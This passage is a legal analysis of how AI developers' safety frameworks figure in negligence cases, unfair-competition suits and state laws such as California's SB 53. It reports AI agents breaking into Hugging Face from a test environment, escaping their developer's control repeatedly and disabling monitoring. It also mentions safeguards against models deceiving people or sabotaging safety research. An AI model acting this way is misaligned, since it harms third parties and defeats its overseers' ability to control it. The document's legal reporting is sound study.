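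This reason is stronger for a published framework than for a store manual. Shoppers don't choose Wal-Mart because of its instructions on mopping floors, but frontier developers publish frameworks partly to persuade governments, customers and the public to trust them with dangerous technology. A developer that has benefited from that trust has less reason to complain when a court takes its promises seriously. The argument is strongest for people who relied on the promise. It is weaker for a stranger who never heard of it, but the stranger can still use the framework to show that the developer knew of the danger and thought the precaution feasible. The Indiana approach suits both cases because the jury can see the document without the judge telling them that it defines reasonable care.

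Many commitments in these frameworks are also hard to portray as going beyond reasonable care. OpenAI, for example, would struggle to argue that a reasonable company would deploy a model above its "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine the AI system itself and treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would avoid disputes about a policy's purpose and would suit a case about a missing filter. It seems less helpful when the alleged mistake was a decision by managers, such as cutting a test short.

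### *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar suits

Claimants are already using an AI company's published rules in injury cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and selling a defective product, among other claims. Their complaint relies partly on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave.

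The parents mostly argue that OpenAI's published rules were part of what was wrong with the product, rather than that OpenAI broke them. According to the complaint, the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume that users had good intentions and not to ask them to clarify what they meant. The parents also allege that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright, but only had to take extra care with requests about suicide. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide twice before Adam's death. They say its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued.

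This largely avoids the rule about internal policies, which protects companies only when their standards exceed reasonable care. The copyright comparison serves the same purpose as the police rules in *Dillenbeck*, since it suggests that a firm refusal was technically possible. The allegation that OpenAI weakened its rules is more vulnerable, because OpenAI can argue that its earlier rules went further than the law required and that it was free to relax them.

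OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid users to get around the safeguards. OpenAI is using its own published rules as a defence. The argument has some force on causation, but a jury might doubt it if the company expected many teenagers to ignore the terms.

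The timing of a rule also matters. To prove that a company was negligent, claimants in California cannot use safety measures it took after an injury. The state's Evidence Code bars this because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. The state's Supreme Court has held that the bar does not apply to strict product liability, so the Raines might be able to use evidence for their product claims that they could not use for their negligence claim.

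An early ruling on duty came in a case against another company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Ramakrishnan lists among the first major batch of tort suits about foundation models. A Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, holding that the company may have owed a duty of care because releasing its app to the public had created a foreseeable risk of harm. The judge did not need a published promise to reach that conclusion. The ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

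In another Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The reasoning in *Garcia* helps the plaintiff less here because the harm came from a user who attacked other people. A company's published claim that it watches for violent users could matter more to the victims of such an attack than it did to Garcia.

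More cases are coming. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four new private injury suits in San Francisco on one day in October, the same day eight states sued OpenAI over its safety claims. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law had already filed a dozen with other lawyers, and a California court is handling many of them together. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

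Most of these claimants used the product or are relatives of someone who did. They rely less on a framework to establish a duty, because a company that releases a product normally owes its users some care. Frameworks for severe risks matter more to strangers, such as the patients of a clinic that criminals have attacked.

### Which sentences could create a duty

The most basic test the cases suggest is whether a published sentence is specific enough for an outsider to tell if the company did what it described. It also matters whether the sentence describes current practice or a future plan. Vedanta said it was already carrying out the training and monitoring it described, whereas a plan for future models is closer to the bare promise on which the *Restatement* takes no position.

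The available argument depends on whom the sentence addresses. Advice to users can support a user's claim of reliance. A statement to business customers can lead them to drop their own checks, which helps the people they serve bring a claim under section 324A. A claim to investors or the public fits Lord Briggs's idea of holding out, at least in England. Instructions to staff are closest to Wal-Mart's manual and usually serve only as evidence of care.

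The sentences in this table are invented, but developers publish similar ones.

| Sentence | Could it help create a duty? | What else could it prove? |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor all accounts for cyberattacks and suspend offenders within an hour." | Quite possibly, above all to people whom a customer stopped protecting because of it | That fast suspension is practicable |
| "If you mention suicide, our assistant will direct you to a crisis line." | Yes, to users who relied on it | That the company foresaw suicidal users |
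| "Our staff test every major release for hacking ability." | Perhaps, if customers skipped their own tests | That the company knew of the danger and could test for it |
| "We will pause development if our safeguards prove inadequate." | Probably not, because it concerns the future and leaves the company to judge | That the company considered a pause possible |
| "We are committed to the highest standards of safety." | No | Very little |

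A developer could add a disclaimer that its framework creates no obligations to anyone. This would weaken a claim based on reliance, especially by a business that read the disclaimer. It would do much less to protect a developer that monitored its users carelessly, because the duty to take care would come from the monitoring, not the document.

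## Unfair-competition law and false safety claims

A public authority can act on a false safety claim even if the developer owed nobody a duty of care and nobody relied on the claim. American states, the US federal government and the European Union all forbid businesses to mislead the public, and most of these laws also forbid "unfair" practices without listing them. The word "unfair" in these statutes is the closest thing common-law judges have to a general clause.

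### California's Unfair Competition Law

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code defines unfair competition as any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", along with misleading advertising. Each adjective is a separate ground for a claim, which lawyers call a "prong", and one is enough. The law protects consumers and the general public as well as competitors.

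Under the "unlawful" prong, a business that breaks almost any statute or regulation also commits unfair competition, often even if that law gives the claimant no right to sue. Breaking a private standard does not count unless the legislature has made the standard compulsory. California did this for privacy policies, so a website operator that negligently and materially departs from its own posted policy breaks a state statute. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, may have a similar effect on safety frameworks.

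The "fraudulent" prong is much wider than ordinary fraud. The state does not have to prove that the business intended to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. It must show that the practice is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public, and a literally true statement can meet that standard if it leaves out something important.

The attorney general and local prosecutors can sue, and so can anyone who lost money or property because of the practice. Voters added the loss requirement in 2004, after lawyers had filed many suits for clients who had lost nothing. The court can order the business to stop and to return money it took, but it cannot award damages. Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties, which are capped at $2,500 per violation.

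The penalty can be large because each misleading communication may count as a violation. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 per violation, so the total covers about 240,000 violations.

The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that a judge, not a jury, decides these cases, even when the state seeks penalties. A single judge therefore interprets "unfair", as a civil-law judge interprets "good faith".

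### What "unfair" means

For years, California courts called a business practice unfair if it offended an established public policy, was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, or substantially injured consumers. They weighed the practice's usefulness to the business against the harm it did. This test left plenty of room for private codes of ethics, since a judge deciding what is unethical in a trade will naturally want to know what the trade itself condemns.

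California's Supreme Court narrowed the test for unfairness in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). Los Angeles Cellular was one of only two companies licensed to provide mobile service in its area. It sold phones below cost to attract subscribers, and shops that sold phones but no service could not match its prices. The court found the old test too vague to guide businesses. It held that when a competitor sues, a judge must tie any finding of unfairness to a policy that the legislature has declared or to actual or threatened harm to competition. The court added that judges may not condemn conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but that the lack of a statute prohibiting conduct does not amount to permission.

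*Cel-Tech* left open what "unfair" means when consumers sue, and the state's appeal courts have disagreed since. Some still weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others require a link to the policy of a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation. A third group has adopted the federal test for unfair practices.

The choice of test affects how a claimant can use a safety framework. Suppose a developer releases a model without the outside testing its framework requires, but says nothing misleading about it. Under the old test, the claimant could cite the framework and the Seoul commitments as signs that the industry considers such a release irresponsible. Under the stricter reading of *Cel-Tech*, the claimant would first need a statute whose policy the release offends, such as one against computer crime. The framework could then help show what that policy requires of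 a developer, much as the New Jersey court used the pharmacists' code in *Kalman*.

### Why federal law gives public policy a smaller role

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. In the 1970s, the FTC read "unfair" broadly and proposed restricting television advertising aimed at young children. Critics accused it of acting as a national nanny, and Congress cut back its powers.

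In 1994, Congress amended the FTC Act so that the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Commission may consider established public policies as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision. Section 138 of the German Civil Code, by contrast, does not require injury to consumers.

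A private ethics code therefore adds little to a federal unfairness case. It might show that a precaution was practicable, but the FTC would still have to prove the injury.

These limits do not apply to deception. The FTC needs to show only that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them. It has brought dozens of cases against companies that claimed to belong to the privacy programmes between the United States and the European Union when they had not joined or had let their membership lapse. Joining was voluntary, but the false claims broke the law. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to press reports listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

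### Nike's statements about its factories

Companies often object that their statements on public issues are free speech. The leading case on this objection began in the 1990s, when critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. It claimed that its contractors' workers received at least the legal wage and that factories met local health and safety rules. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that these claims were false. He did not allege any personal loss, because the law did not yet require it.

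In 2002, California's Supreme Court allowed the suit by four votes to three. The First Amendment broadly protects public debate, including many false statements, but it does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. The majority treated Nike's statements as commercial because Nike was in business, was addressing actual and potential customers, and was making factual claims about its own operations. The dissenting judges objected that Nike's critics could speak with full protection on the same subject while Nike could not.

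The US Supreme Court agreed to hear *Nike v. Kasky*, then dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding it. Nike settled a few months later by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors working conditions. Justice Breyer had wanted the Court to decide the case, and he was especially worried that the law let people who had not been injured sue over political disagreements. The 2004 amendment has since addressed much of that concern.

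The California ruling still binds the state's lower courts, and it fits much of a safety framework well. A statement that "our staff test every major release for hacking ability" is a factual claim by a business about its own operations. It is less certain that the audience counts as commercial, because developers write frameworks partly for governments and researchers. But Nike's letters also reached people who were not buying shoes, and companies that buy AI services read safety documents. A court would probably give full free-speech protection to a chief executive's essay on whether AI will end civilisation, because the essay contributes to a public debate.

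### Breaking a code in the European Union

Directive 2005/29, the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, has both a general clause and a specific rule on codes of conduct. Under the general clause in Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to significantly distort an average consumer's decisions. The directive defines professional diligence by honest market practice, good faith in the trader's field, or both, so judges applying it consult much the same material as they do under section 242.

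Article 6(2)(b) covers a business that breaks a code it had undertaken to follow. The practice is misleading if:

- the commitment is firm and verifiable, not merely an aspiration;
- the business indicates in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it; and
- the breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have taken.

The rule does not apply to businesses that haven't signed a code, so the German drug companies' association could not have used it against the non-member in the FSA case. Lying about membership is easy to punish, because the directive's blacklist bans any business from falsely claiming to have signed a code, whatever effect the claim has on consumers.

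Some of the Seoul commitments would meet the first condition. Anyone can check, for example, whether a signatory published its framework on time, but the promise to keep severe risks below an "intolerable" level is much harder to verify. A company that signed, advertised the fact and published nothing would therefore be the easiest to challenge. A court would still have to accept that the commitments are a code of conduct in the directive's sense and that consumers choose a chatbot partly because its maker signed them.

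A framework that one developer wrote for itself fits the directive's definition of a code less well, since that definition refers to rules for "traders who undertake to be bound". A claimant would do better to use Article 6(1), which prohibits false information about a product's main characteristics or the extent of a trader's commitments.

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has required a company that advertises its future environmental performance to have a detailed and realistic plan, with verifiable commitments that an independent expert regularly checks. No equivalent rule covers promises about the safety of future AI models.

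### The July 2026 incident and California's suit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents in one of its test environments had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to the state of California, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

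California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a common-law wrong that covers unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Both claims concern how OpenAI tests models internally, so the case does not depend on what any customer did with ChatGPT.

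The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about that testing. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

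Breaking an internal policy is not in itself unfair competition, but it matters here because OpenAI had allegedly told the public that the safeguards were in place. The policies may help show that this was false. Bonta also cites OpenAI's later publications. According to Boone, one disclosed that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring, and another found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

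California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices. No court appears to have ruled on these requests by early December.

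OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It pointed to its actions since July, including publishing a technical report and a separate independent report, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. It has also created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which agents depart from its instructions or goals.

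The first part of this reply might help against the claim that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, because it suggests that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents. It is a poor answer to the deception claim, because if every laboratory struggles to contain its agents, one that tells the public it has them under constant oversight is more likely to be misleading people. The steps since July matter mainly for whether the court still needs to issue an order.

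### The other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face incident. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. The state seeks damages, a court order, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

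In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state relies on OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", its assurances to parents that ChatGPT suits teenagers, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state also objects that OpenAI's advertisements for using ChatGPT on a farm or for healthcare did not mention that the chatbot makes mistakes.

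Florida's lawyers bring no federal claim against OpenAI. They cite federal statutes "only to underscore public policy and standards" that help show why its conduct was unfair, much as a civil-law judge uses outside material to give content to a general clause. Florida's legislature has told courts to give great weight to how federal authorities interpret section 5 of the FTC Act, but some of the state's appeal courts have kept the older test, under which a practice that offends public policy can be unfair. That test would suit Florida's argument better.

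Florida's complaint uses OpenAI's Model Spec for a different purpose, to argue that the state's courts have power over the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the group. Florida bases this argument partly on the fact that the foundation publishes the rules for how ChatGPT behaves in the state. The Zambian villagers used Vedanta's publications in a similar way.

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from letting minors in Florida use it. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

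Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking the chatbot was adequately tested, and blame it for harm to teenagers and for hacking by its agents. The states rely on consumer-protection statutes, which typically allow a court to stop a practice and impose penalties. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

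The states' allegations may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Old violations can still lead to penalties, but the timing may make it harder to get an order changing the product, which requires a reason to think the problem continues. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer, and in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

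### A suit built on warnings

The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November rely on warnings of danger rather than claims of safety. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also quote Anthropic's filing to go public, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

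The nonprofits do not allege that these warnings were false. They write that the companies "are not wrong", and use the warnings to show that the companies know the danger. Their claim therefore rests on the "unlawful" prong. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

1. having AI systems improve themselves recursively;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
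3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

For each practice they challenge, the nonprofits must identify a law that it breaks. Hacking is already a crime, but the statutes generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts without instructions. No California statute prohibits developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property. These accusations closely follow the definition of a nuisance in the state's Civil Code.

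They ask the judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. The defendants had not filed a response by 13 November, and the judge does not appear to have ruled since.

### Vague praise and specific claims

Advertisers may exaggerate in general terms, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable people do not take such praise literally. In a 2003 case about satellite television, a California appeal court held that "crystal clear" pictures and "CD quality" sound were puffery. It ruled that the company's statements that customers would get 50 channels and a seven-day programme guide were factual claims that the customers could sue over.

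OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission resembles the promise of crystal-clear pictures. Altman's phrase "Ph.D. level experts" is probably puffery too, although a judge might take it more seriously if the company had backed it with benchmark results. An assurance that staff constantly monitor certain experiments is more like the promise of 50 channels, because logs and staffing records would show whether it was true. California therefore has the better deception claim if it can produce statements as definite as its summary of them. The assurance that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers falls in between, because a parent would not read it as a guarantee but would expect the company to have tested whether it was true.

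Promises about the future are also hard to challenge, because a developer that promises to pause if its safeguards fail, and later changes its mind, has not necessarily lied. The claimant would have to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after dropping it.

### Belief and loss

California can sue over OpenAI's assurances without finding a customer who read them, but since the 2004 amendment, a private claimant must show that they relied on a false claim and lost money as a result. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." met this requirement, even though the locks worked, because some of the parts or the assembly were foreign and they would not have bought the locks without the label. A customer who paid for an AI service because of the developer's claims about testing could make the same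 argument even if the service never failed, though few consumers read such claims before they subscribe.

The nonprofits bought nothing in reliance on the warnings they quote. They say they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the harms that AI could cause. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, which had spent staff time helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy. An organisation must have spent the resources on its existing mission, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count. A consumer group that was already working on AI before it decided to sue would have the best chance.

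Public authorities also find it easier to get evidence. A private claimant in California has to prove that an advertising claim is false and cannot demand that the company justify it, whereas the attorney general can demand the supporting evidence and issue subpoenas before suing. These powers have limits in practice. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

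### Ordering a developer to change its practices

If California proves only that OpenAI described its testing falsely, a court would most naturally order the company to stop making the false statements. OpenAI could comply by admitting that nobody watches its experiments constantly, without changing its practices. To change how the company develops models, the state has to show that the practices themselves are unfair, unlawful or a nuisance.

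Large nuisance suits against manufacturers have had mixed results. In 2017, a California appeal court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing that it was dangerous. They had to pay for its removal from older houses, and later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it thought nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI is stronger than either in one respect, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face from the company's test environment, so the harm did not depend on the actions of a customer or criminal.

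The court would then have to write an enforceable order. The FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme after a file with details of about 9,300 patients turned up on a file-sharing network. A federal appeal court set the order aside in 2018 because it did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. An order not to develop models without "independent guardrails", as Florida requests, could fail for the same reason unless it specified the guardrails.

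Private standards could help courts write enforceable orders. If a developer's framework already requires a named test, a judge can order the developer to carry it out, using the framework's definite wording instead of designing a safety regime. If the framework promises only "adequate" safeguards, an order to provide them would have the same problem as the FTC's order against LabMD, which was too vague to enforce.

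Courts may also decline to act. In California, they can refuse to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex policy or constant supervision, as an appeal court did in 2007 in a case about staffing levels in nursing homes. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI argued in an earlier lawsuit that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The claimant replied that Congress had done nothing. Inaction by Congress does not give a court the necessary expertise, but a judge has less reason to defer when there is no regulator.

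These objections apply most strongly to the nonprofits' request. To freeze development at five companies, a judge would have to weigh medical and economic benefits against a risk that experts disagree about, and the Dutch appeal court in the Shell case would not even choose between competing climate figures. An order that OpenAI contain its test agents, and let an outside auditor check that it has done so, is far more modest and responds to something that has already happened.

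Free-speech protections could also limit some orders. Florida wants to restrict ChatGPT's use of first-person language, which concerns the chatbot's words rather than OpenAI's claims about it. The judge in the *Garcia* case was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but no higher court has settled the question.

Most changes to company practice come from settlements, where a company can accept duties that a court might hesitate to impose. In 2019, Facebook paid the FTC $5 billion over broken privacy promises and agreed to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to stronger protections for children as part of an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state.

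OpenAI may be moving in that direction. Bot Mutiny reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's September motion and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Florida's lawyers argue that the defendants have publicly endorsed the restrictions the state requests and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". A company that wants to slow down may prefer a court order to an agreement with its competitors, because another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

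## Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

A judge in a negligence or contract case can give a safety framework a lot of weight, a little or none. Three American states have passed laws that remove some of that discretion by requiring developers to follow the rules they write for their own models. The state does not have to prove that an industry custom or a duty of care existed, or that a customer relied on the framework.

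### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central clause requires large developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The act does not cover models trained with less, however capable they are.

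The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so the developer chooses its own tests and decides how definite its promises are. One topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a developer's framework commits it to ISO/IEC 42001, the duty to comply covers that standard too.

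The act covers only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

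A developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The act's ban on misleading statements makes that risky, because anyone reading the old version online would think the safeguard was still in place.

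When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The summary gives outsiders some of the evidence that a written policy alone does not provide.

The ban on misleading statements covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A claim that an executive honestly believed but never checked does not qualify. California's Unfair Competition Law has no such exemption, which may be one reason for the state to sue under it instead.

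Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. The act does not define what counts as a single violation, and the total would grow quickly if a court counted every misleading statement or every release separately.

The final amendments weakened the act. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the exemption for good-faith statements, and narrowed the definition of some critical safety incidents, which now have to cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

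Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrower definition soon mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died, and the state said the incident did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, whatever their own policies said.

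OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also accept anonymous reports from these employees and update the person who reported every month on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it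 would have dismissed them anyway.

The definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who happens to find a falsified test may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed the definition.

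Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. That section also protects employees who refuse to take part in activity that would violate a statute. The engineer who refused to release a model before an outside team had finished its tests would therefore have a much stronger case in California than in Colorado, where the company had broken only its own rule. If her employer were a large developer in California, breaking that rule would also violate SB 53, which would give her the statutory basis for public policy that the state's Supreme Court required in *Green v. Ralee*.

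### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the legislature passed the act, the governor negotiated amendments that replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

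New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. New York also lets a new office in a state department make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office could respond to vague frameworks faster than a legislature, depending on how broadly it reads its mandate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no section on whistleblowers.

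Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. It goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Audits could help with the hardest problem in enforcing a framework, which is finding out what happened inside the company. Their value will depend on how much the auditors can see and whether they can criticise a developer that pays them.

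### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The February 2026 accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

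OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's tests had found no long-range autonomy, though the company said it had no definitive way to measure this.

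If the framework had been a contract, a court would usually have resolved a real ambiguity against OpenAI, because OpenAI wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, although judges must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A court should still be sceptical when a developer first explains its wording on releasing a model that the wording would have restricted, because otherwise companies would benefit from drafting badly.

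In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It divides severe risks into four categories and defines capability tiers 1 to 3 for each category except harmful manipulation. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had since released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes on tests of its models.

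| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to OpenAI | To define its own approach to the most serious risks | To explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Ratings | "High" and "Critical" | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Loss of control | Not assessed, according to the Midas Project | One of the four categories, though OpenAI calls most of its tiers "exploratory" |
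| Published rating for GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" for cyber risk | None |

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework shows how its practices fit specific regulations. This does not answer the complaint, because OpenAI states in the newer document that it is the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53. OpenAI therefore has its clearest statutory duty to follow that document.

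OpenAI has a better defence in the wording of its promise. It promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promised to publish them. For cyber risk, it could also argue that "Critical" conveys the same information as tier 3, because OpenAI defines the two in almost the same terms.

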